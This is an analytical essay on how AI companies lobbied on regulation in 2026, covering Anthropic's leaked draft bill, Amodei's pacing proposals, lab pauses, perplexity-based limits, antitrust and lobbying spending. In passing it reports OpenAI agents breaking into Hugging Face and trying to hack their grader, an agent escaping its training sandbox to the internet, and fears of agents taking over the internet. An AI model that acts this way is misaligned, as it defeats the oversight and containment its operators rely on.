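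But the draft would have protected Anthropic poorly against a repeat of June, when Commerce used export controls. Cimino said the draft left those controls alone. If so, a hostile official could have kept using them and ignored the new court procedure. If Cimino was wrong, and the ban on suspensions by other officials did cover export controls, the draft would have removed the only power the government had shown it could use quickly. Even if the draft left export controls alone, the new procedure might have made officials more reluctant to use them, and a court might have taken the new law as a reason to interpret the old one narrowly.

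Fear of the federal executive does not explain the limits on the states. A company that expects a federal agency to abuse its power, or to favour politically friendly firms, has a reason to want state legislatures and courts to keep their power. Stopping a state from suspending a model would instead protect a developer from the risk that fifty governments might each try to block its products. That is a legitimate worry for a company with national customers, but it is unrelated to the events of June.

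The framework had also listed protections against abuse that would not make it harder to stop a dangerous model. An agency would have had to hold all models of equivalent ability to the same standard, and a developer could have challenged the agency's decisions in an expedited court review. Rules like these make it harder to single out one company.

### Amodei's reply

In the December post about Anthropic's lobbying, which 凤凰网 translated, Amodei says congressional offices had asked for the framework in legislative language, and he told his team to go ahead to show the company was not just posing in public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that the team went beyond its task. Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes: the text looked too much like a complete bill, and its preemption was too broad.

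Amodei also said that he had not read the draft. He wrote that if Anthropic had seriously been trying to pass the bill, he would have read every word twice, as he did with SB 1047, and spent weeks discussing it in Washington. The draft's empty findings and missing penalties support his account. The draft is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic's policy staff and lawyers wanted than of Amodei's views. However, congressional offices could have copied the text into a bill whether or not he had read it, and in October Cimino defended the purpose of the court procedure as the company's own.

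Amodei claimed that Anthropic advocates the same things in private as it proposes in its framework and essays. A comparison of the two texts does not support this claim.

| Subject | Framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies as an evaluator | Published standards, and perhaps a licence | Evaluators certify themselves and register |
| Who pays evaluators | Government or pooled funding | The developer may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
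| Updating the rules | Yearly review of who must comply, and possibly wider rulemaking | No power to set standards for evaluators or safe models |
| Blocking a model | Several options, from agency orders to lawsuits | A lawsuit that Commerce must prove without deference |
| Overriding state law | Only for a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Disclosure, incident reports, evaluation and suspensions |

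Some of the differences do not break a promise, because Anthropic had only suggested "exploring" a licence for evaluators, had said that rulemaking could "potentially" play a broader part, and had told legislators that they might begin with lighter enforcement. But the framework set an explicit condition for preemption, and the draft did not meet it. Amodei now says that federal rules should serve mainly as a floor, which goes beyond both the framework and Cimino's promise to make the wording more precise.

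Amodei's most interesting argument is that giving an agency broad power to block models may in practice be laxer than requiring it to persuade a judge. Having to explain its decisions in court teaches an agency to be careful. With unlimited discretion, it never has to develop a rigorous procedure and may approve products with little scrutiny.

He gave no example, but the airbag dispute of the 1980s is one. When the Supreme Court made regulators give better reasons for dropping the automatic-restraint rule, they wrote a new one and cars became safer. In that case, though, the agency had to justify leaving people unprotected. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to justify blocking a model but not leaving it alone, so an agency that wanted to avoid trouble could have done nothing. Amodei's argument best supports requiring Commerce to explain publicly why it had not gone to court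 after an evaluator reported an imminent risk.

The strictness of such agencies is also hard to judge. An agency that has to win in court will bring only its strongest cases, and will look rigorous partly because it has dropped the others. Even if Amodei is right that explaining decisions improves them, an agency could explain a block a few days afterward instead of beforehand.

He does not know whether Anthropic will draft legislative language again. He thinks an informal framework, from which members of Congress could take what they liked, might work better. That would spare the company another leaked bill, but the June framework was that kind of document, and readers could not tell from it what Anthropic would ask for in the text of a bill.

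## Voluntary limits and calls for shared ones, late 2026

While Anthropic's draft bill was circulating in Washington, Anthropic and OpenAI were also slowing some of their own work and asking for limits on every leading developer. A firm may lose customers to its rivals if it slows down alone, but very little if they slow down too. Comparing the limits a firm accepts by itself with the limits it wants for everyone therefore gives some evidence of how much it would give up for safety.

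### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up the development of new AI, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

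Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek similar arrangements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which opened the company to inspection without slowing it down.

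Altman agreed within hours, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. According to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he backed independent auditors and shared standards but warned against concentrating AI power among a few. At the White House on 29 September, the leading labs signed a voluntary accord that left them to police themselves. Congress had passed no new law by the end of November.

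On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a proposed federal law. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or evaluators they licensed, would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company. Developers could not use a model with significantly greater abilities to improve future models until a waiting period had passed, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days. The government could block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

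These proposals were stricter than the leaked September draft on both evaluators and blocking. Amodei also wanted existing liability law to stay in full force, so that obeying the new rules would not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes that passage and strongly agrees with it. Anthropic had not asked for liability when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025. But Amodei's essay is an outline, like Anthropic's June framework, and the company's staff weakened several parts of that framework when they turned it into a bill.

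### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety and security work, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

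Estimates of how much the delay mattered differ widely. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. Both could be right, since a company can lose weeks of sales while its research hardly slows. Anthropic kept running smaller experiments, which Amodei conceded in a footnote would recover some of the lost time.

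Caution can also help a company's business. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He hopes this will make rivals copy the practices, but it also means that a public pause earns Anthropic some goodwill among researchers, and good ones are scarce. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. This is weak evidence of how investors reacted, since the shares had fallen below their offer price a week earlier and could have been recovering for other reasons.

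Anthropic would probably have done part of this work anyway. It had a commercial reason to protect its weights, and therefore to find and fix the more than 18,000 security issues Amodei mentioned. He also disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused general releases of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not good enough. Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June on government orders, so it had reason to avoid another dispute over safety. The transfer of 100 people off the teams that produce new models is harder to explain commercially.

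The delay is easy to reverse, since Anthropic alone decides when to resume. Amodei said he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. An extension would be a stronger signal than the first delay, because the company would be giving up a date it had announced to investors.

Outsiders can only partly verify Anthropic's declared pause in pretraining. Under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would expose a fake pause. Anthropic had also gone public earlier that month, so a false account of its schedule could lead to shareholder lawsuits.

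The embedded evaluators are the best check. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Their access makes it harder for the company to mislead the public about what happens inside, but the public still can't see for itself. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state which ones depended on the redacted material. This is an improvement on Anthropic's own reports, about which Amodei wrote in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years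 to Understand His Models*, 2026).

### Fourteen days alone, sixty for everyone

Anthropic also adopted its own 14-day waiting period between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to improve the abilities of later models. Amodei called this an experiment and acknowledged that it was much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wanted the law to require.

Lifland's estimates suggest that this modest rule matters more than the six-week delay, because it applies to one model after another and the delay happens only once. If Anthropic kept to the rule while AI takes over AI research, he expects it to push back full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. The longer wait would push back these milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively, on the generous assumption that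 it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

Amodei is therefore asking the whole industry to wait 90 days, four to six times as long as the wait his company has accepted. *The Straits Times* saw the difference as a sign of investor pressure. He might also sincerely want 90 days but think that a company waiting that long alone would fall behind. Or he might expect Congress to do nothing, in which case he could propose 90 days without Anthropic having to wait that long. Anthropic could show which is closer to the truth by lengthening its own wait as its lead grows, or by backing a bill that requires 90 days.

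A waiting period for unusually capable models binds the companies that are ahead and gain most from using their own models in research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so Anthropic would be among the companies that lost most, which counts in Amodei's favour. Anthropic could avoid the wait under its voluntary version, because it decides which of its models advance the frontier. Amodei's legal version would give a qualified agency the power to lengthen the wait.

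### OpenAI's pause and its call for limits

OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its isolated training environment and reached the internet. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The pause may well have hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic's delay hurt Anthropic, because OpenAI stopped testing as well as training. But it is weaker evidence of the company's values, because it followed a failure, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, and even a company that cared only about its business would want to find out how an agent had got out.

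On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose control of the future by building it, and that every leading lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

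Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it, as Constantin points out, and they named no law. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary, Downes (2026) called their statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, since they did say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and a developer could fail that test. But OpenAI made no commitment that would constrain it until someone turned the principle into a rule, whereas its June blueprint had been very precise about overriding state laws.

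The statement resembles Altman's 2023 call for licensing, except that OpenAI had now proposed a way of measuring progress and published its own results.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower scores are better, and a score of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word or word fragment as of a coin toss. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

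The choice of measure is itself a provision, because it determines which firms reach a limit first and what they can still do without crossing it. California's 50,000 test miles for driverless cars had this effect, as did the computing thresholds in the AI bills.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the company's case in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict very large amounts of data, and that other techniques mostly harness what the model has learned that way. If so, perplexity should track that underlying ability, and labs could agree not to pass a given score until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out an advantage of measuring the model instead of the computing that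 went into it, which is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing. The employee was unsure, though, that perplexity was the right measure.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He praised OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three objections to basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code by being rewarded for success. Developers could change the figure by adjusting their training or the format of the test. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

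oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. A higher index means a more capable model.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, where three successive Sonnet models had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Recent events also support his third objection. In the Hugging Face attack, according to Amodei, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the program that graded them, and seeking a reward by illegitimate means is a familiar failure of reinforcement learning.

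A limit on loss would first constrain the company that was best at pretraining, and would leave room for one stronger in reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown that they can greatly improve a model without changing its loss, so neither would have to stop. Outsiders can't tell which of them would reach a limit sooner, because each measures loss with its own code and, as oaoage notes, only the trends are comparable. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI tests on its own internal source code. Keeping the test material private prevents rivals from training on it, but also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. A shared limit would need a shared test, and a test made of source code would first constrain the company whose models predict code best.

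Anthropic prefers several measures. In September its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing between uses. Kaplan's December list includes overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit on the last would bind Anthropic early if METR's finding is right. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they also give a company more to argue about when it is near a limit.

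Of two ways to slow the industry, Amodei prefers the one that suits Anthropic better. He is open to capping companies' computing for AI research, but according to CyberScoop he is more enthusiastic about blocking models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities, because this rewards companies for making safer technology. Lifland prefers caps on computing, partly because judging safeguards raises disputes that science cannot yet settle. A safeguards test would bind the companies with the weakest safeguards, and Anthropic has good reason to think it is not one of them, whereas a cap would bind the companies with the most computing.

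Whatever the merits of perplexity, OpenAI's publication of its scores is a better signal than its call for limits. Pachocki admitted that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, and OpenAI cannot undo that disclosure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works with Lifland at the AI Futures Project, thanked OpenAI and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Anthropic published its own curve twelve days after OpenAI's. Amodei hopes competition over safety will work this way, although this time OpenAI went first. Outsiders cannot check either company's figures.

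### Why the firms want shared rules

Both companies argue that being careful alone puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind, and Amodei wrote that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complied. The argument is sound but limited. Four companies that would each slow down if the other three did may all race, even though none wants to, because none will go first.

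RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the LessWrong post, considered the decision from Anthropic's side. If the company thinks rapid development has an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and a 60% chance in a rival's, then stopping alone makes a bad outcome more likely. The 80% estimate is the weak point, because every company can believe that it is the careful one. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's approach draws others into the race to build superintelligence as well as into competition over safety.

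The argument justifies a company's decision to stop short of a long pause, but not a refusal to take easy steps such as admitting evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken some unilateral steps, which makes their appeal for shared rules more credible than Altman's was in 2023.

### Antitrust and entrenchment

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while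 Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

The plaintiffs face a difficulty because executives can praise the same idea in public without having agreed to anything. But good intentions would not excuse a real agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a professional body's argument that public safety justified its ban on competitive bidding. A law that bound every developer would avoid the problem, because the companies would be following a statute rather than an agreement among themselves.

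Altman is right that a company needs no antitrust waiver to test its own models, admit auditors or publish its methods. But he and Brockman later asked for an agreement among labs on how capable their products may become. That kind of agreement is the most exposed to an antitrust suit, and they named no law in their statement that would protect it. Altman may expect governments to pass one, since he told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards.

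An antitrust waiver could serve safety or a cartel, depending on who may join the talks, which subjects it covers, whether officials attend and when it expires. Amodei's request for a narrow one counts slightly in his favour. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for talks on testing methods, but probably not for an agreed limit on capability.

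Coordination among the leading companies also worries people who speak for smaller firms. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" in a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen. He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Engine, the startup lobby, had raised a similar worry about the state laws. In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This gives critics some support, since the leader keeps its lead if every company slows equally.

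The waiting period is a poor example of entrenchment, however, because it would hold back the most capable models while weaker ones caught up. Sacks's objection applies much better to the fixed costs of risk assessments, licensed tests and resident evaluators. How many smaller firms faced those costs would depend on the law's threshold, and the one in Anthropic's June framework would exempt nearly all the firms Sacks had in mind. Pressure to include them is more likely to come from safety advocates, who have long warned that people can download smaller models and remove their safeguards.

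## Studies and spending records across many firms

Someone could use GM's driverless-car bills to argue for distrusting companies, or Anthropic's offer to accept liability to argue for trusting them. Researchers who apply the same procedure to many firms have less room to pick examples that suit them, although they still make choices when designing the procedure.

### What experts think firms want

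Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most interviewees worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed firms using regulation against competitors, and two of them thought it unlikely. One said that AI developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they had no market to protect. That reason no longer applies, since investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion in May 2026. The other said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost billions of dollars, which still holds for the largest models.

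The interviewees disagreed about why a firm would ask for rules. A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want their existing practices written into law, which would spare them new spending and force competitors to match them. A policy analyst thought some companies sincerely prioritized public safety. Grantmakers at a foundation suggested that firms back rules for political advantage when a rival is doing something unpopular.

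Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews and lobbying or similar advocacy in 13. The interviewer had shown them a table of such methods before asking which ones mattered, so the counts partly reflect that table. The sample was also not random. Wei and colleagues also write that many firms are much less supportive of AI regulation in private than in public. One of the two works they cite for this is Perrigo's article on OpenAI and the AI Act, so their remark isn't fresh evidence for an analyst who already knows that case.

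Several interviewees feared that companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, would become the default for regulators. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge similarly argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour the firms. California's SB 53 only partly fits this argument, because a developer writes its own framework but faces fines for breaking it. Yew and Judge explain how firms could use safety in this way but do not measure how often they do.

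### What a sample of news can show

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for signs of capture. They listed 27 mechanisms, ranging from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", and two researchers independently marked the ones they saw in each article. Reuters published 75 of the articles around three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum.

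Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. They marked a mechanism whether or not the company got its way or the public lost out, whereas Wei and colleagues would call it capture only if both happened, so the counts don't show that companies had captured policy in 89% of the stories. Their list includes "ethics washing", which means posing as a guardian of safety without doing anything meaningful, but a sincere safety commitment would not be recorded, so the counts can't show which is more common.

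Lobbying appeared in ten of the 25 shared articles but only about two of the 75 from Reuters, probably because people who study corporate influence share the stories that show it most clearly. Neither figure measures how often companies lobby, since most large ones do so every quarter and reporters write about it only when something unusual happens. News coverage is a better record of open disputes, such as lawsuits over copyright and privacy, than of meetings about the wording of a clause.

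Even people who had helped define the mechanisms found them hard to judge. Before discussing their answers, the two readers agreed completely on 21 articles, partly on 44 and not at all on 35. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which may be right but does not follow from the counts.

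### Comment letters in bulk

An analyst can learn more about specific provisions from comments to the government than from news. In early 2025 the White House received more than 10,000 replies to its request for advice on its AI Action Plan. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of them closely and used a language model to sort the full set by type of sender and by outlook, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". After setting aside 485 as off-topic or too vague, they had 16 replies from big technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and their investors, and 9,318 from everyone else.

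Companies mostly agreed on American leadership, light regulation and federal preemption of state laws, but disagreed about much else. IBM and Microsoft supported voluntary standards, while venture capital firms resisted even compliance rules that larger companies could accept. Anthropic was the main exception, asking for mandatory tests. Startup investors wanted preemption as much as the largest firms did, but they wanted it to spare small companies the cost of complying with many state laws. A request for preemption is therefore weak evidence that a firm wants to protect a dominant position.

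The sorting has two flaws. First, the model was told to place every trade association under "civil society", along with private citizens and non-technology companies such as JPMorgan Chase, so a comparison of industry with civil society counts some industry lobbyists as civil society. Second, the model was told to label a reply "National Security Hawk" if it stressed American leadership in AI. The White House had asked for a plan to secure that leadership, so the label partly reflects the question rather than the company's view. Carvão and colleagues found that two language models agreed on about 85% of the outlook labels, but two models can make the same mistake. Their paper has had no formal review, and because Carvão is a former IBM executive, its favourable description of IBM is worth checking against IBM's letter.

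Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals or requests for information about AI. Companies cited fewer than any other kind of organisation. At equal length, a comment from a university or civil-society group had more than twice as many citations as one from a business, and a trade association's had about 1.7 times as many. Trade associations also cited legal sources about three times as often as companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms speak from experience while their associations make the legal case. If so, an analyst who reads only a firm's own letters will miss some of its arguments about wording.

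These results count against the fear that companies overwhelm agencies with technical evidence that nobody else can match, at least in public comments. Tran and colleagues also say that citing so little conflicts with companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking". That is less convincing, because an engineer can give useful evidence about how a company tests its product without citing anything. They write that businesses most often refer to their own research, but in their figures it made up about 16% of the research businesses cited, compared with 40% for universities. They did not record what each comment asked for, so their data cannot be used to link a firm's evidence to the provision it wanted.

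In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied whether comments change federal rules, using more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that agencies tended to change final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. Businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters. Earlier studies had found little evidence of such an advantage. A match between comments and rule changes doesn't show whether agencies favored businesses or found their objections better informed.

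Tran and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the places where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that agencies do this to protect their rules in court. An agency's mention of a firm's letter is therefore poor evidence of influence, and weaker than the California proposal's adoption of Waymo's reasoning on repeated attestations.

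### Scoring words against lobbying

Researchers have also tried to grade companies on how their lobbying compares with a standard of good policy. The best-known system covers climate policy and comes from InfluenceMap, a London think tank.

1. They choose about a dozen policy questions, such as carbon taxes or support for renewable energy.
2. For each question they look separately at different kinds of evidence, including the company's website, its executives' statements, its replies to official consultations and press reports.
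3. They compare each piece of evidence with a benchmark, taken mainly from the UN's climate science panel or from a government's proposed policy, and score it from +2 for strong support to −2 for opposition.
4. They combine the scores into a weighted average, which they express on a scale from 0 to 100.
5. They score the company's trade associations in the same way and use both results to give the company a grade from A+ to F.

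InfluenceMap separately reports how actively a company lobbies, because a hostile company matters less if it rarely contacts officials. Including trade associations is a strength, since a company can otherwise keep opposition to a bill off its own record by letting an association oppose it.

Whether a position counts as support depends on the benchmark. Climate policy has a temperature goal that governments have agreed on and a scientific panel that advises them, but AI policy has neither. Suppose one judge wants strong state laws and another wants a single strict federal law. Both score two imaginary firms on three questions, using the +2 to −2 scale. Firm X backs federal testing and preemption and opposes a state bill. Firm Y takes no position on federal testing, opposes preemption and backs the state bill.

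| | Federal testing | Preemption | State bill | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm X, judge who wants state laws | +2 | −2 | −2 | 33 |
| Firm Y, judge who wants state laws | 0 | +2 | +2 | 83 |
| Firm X, judge who wants one federal law | +2 | +2 | +2 | 100 |
| Firm Y, judge who wants one federal law | 0 | −2 | −2 | 17 |

The judges have the same facts but rank the firms in opposite orders. An analyst who rejects the benchmark can still compare a firm's scores for different kinds of evidence. If a firm scores +2 for its speeches about a rule and −1 for its letters about the same rule, a judge with the opposite view might give −2 and +1, and both would see a gap of three points.

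The July 2025 version of the Future of Life Institute's lobbying indicator for AI firms is a table of evidence without scores or scoring steps. It covers seven companies and three subjects: the EU's AI Act, state safety bills and preemption. The Institute found nothing public for the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, and for xAI it found only Elon Musk's post in favour of SB 1047. A blank entry could mean that a company does not lobby or that it lobbies without public record, and a grade based on the table could not distinguish the two.

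The table's summaries are least reliable on individual clauses. It lists OpenAI as objecting to SB 1047's requirements for third-party evaluations and incident reporting, but Senator Wiener complained that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. It also lists Meta as objecting to licensing, which the bill did not require. The Institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and a reader who thinks SB 1047 was a bad bill would count opposition to it in a company's favour.

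### Lobbying totals

Federal lobbying disclosures record money, so using them doesn't require judging policy. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), up from $5.8 million a year earlier (Axios, 2025, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*). Combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia is growing much faster. It reached $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier and 23% more than in the second quarter, according to POGO. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

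Organisations that use the same filings do not always report the same totals. POGO's percentages imply that the three firms spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. But Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, gives $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, a total of $4.4 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported, which a company's own total should already include.

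Totals for the larger companies also differ between sources. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million from 11 technology companies in the first quarter. Quartz (2026) reported $21.25 million from only five companies in the second quarter, nearly unchanged from the first. These totals are useful for following a trend in one organisation's figures but risky to compare between organisations.

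Broader counts of lobbyists are even weaker evidence of what firms want. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI issues at least once in 2025. Those issues included data centres and driverless cars, and the count would include a hospital's lobbyist who listed AI in a single quarter. Public Citizen, which wants stronger regulation, writes that the surge in lobbyists has throttled federal rules, but a head count cannot show that. Some of those lobbyists represent groups that want more protection from AI companies. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and that a body representing songwriters and publishers spent more on lobbyists than Anthropic did.

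Spending shows how much an issue matters to a firm and when it began to matter, which letters cannot. A company can sign letters on ten bills with almost no effort, but time its lobbyists spend on one bill is unavailable for others. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* connects the increase with the company's quarrel with the White House, which would make the increase defensive. But by the same article's figures, Anthropic had raised its spending in almost every quarter since the end of 2023, when Joe Biden was still president, so the quarrel can explain only part of the growth.

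The reports still don't show which side a firm took. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls in the second quarter of 2026. The company had long wanted tighter limits on sending advanced chips to China, but in June the government had used export controls against Anthropic's own models. The filing could refer to lobbying for stronger government powers, weaker ones, or both.

### The rival super PACs

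Campaign money shows which side a firm supports, because it helps one candidate and hurts another. By July 2026 the AI industry had committed at least $265 million through super PACs to influence regulation before the midterm elections, according to Quartz. Anthropic has paid for much of the campaign in favor of regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money" was against it.

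Leading the Future, which favours lighter rules, was holding $31 million for the midterms, according to Axios. Earle (2026) reports in a New York Post article, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, that a second donation in late July doubled Anthropic's gift to Public First Action to $40 million. Earle calls the group a super PAC, though Axios had described it as a nonprofit. The group had spent little of the money by September. Its disclosed spending included about $100,000 on an advertisement for Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat who favours government oversight of AI.

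The two sides fought most directly over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. Public First Action gave $3 million to a PAC supporting him, as part of a $10 million effort by groups linked to Anthropic. Leading the Future paid for attacks on him, and he lost the Democratic nomination to Micah Lasher. The result does not show that the money decided the race, since voters had many reasons to choose between the two candidates.

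The race does help in interpreting Leading the Future's public statements. The network's offshoot Build American AI had endorsed Illinois's SB 315, a close relative of the RAISE Act. That endorsement came late and cost nothing, whereas opposing Bores cost the network money. If the two conflict, the spending is better evidence of what the network's donors want. They may not conflict, because the RAISE Act that Bores first got through the legislature was stricter than the version that became law, and his opponents may have expected him to seek stricter rules in Congress.

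Some members of Congress suspect that Anthropic's spending is meant to shut out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis and former diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." David Sacks made much the same charge against Amodei's plan. Here too the charge is weak, because the RAISE Act and Anthropic's June framework both put their main duties on the largest developers.

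Anthropic donated $40 million, about eleven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, to a cause that most of its large rivals oppose. Even so, the amount is tiny for so valuable a company. The donations are a stronger signal than an endorsement, but they do not show which clauses Anthropic would insist on. The second donation arrived in late July, before Anthropic's staff had finished the draft bill that would have let evaluators certify themselves.
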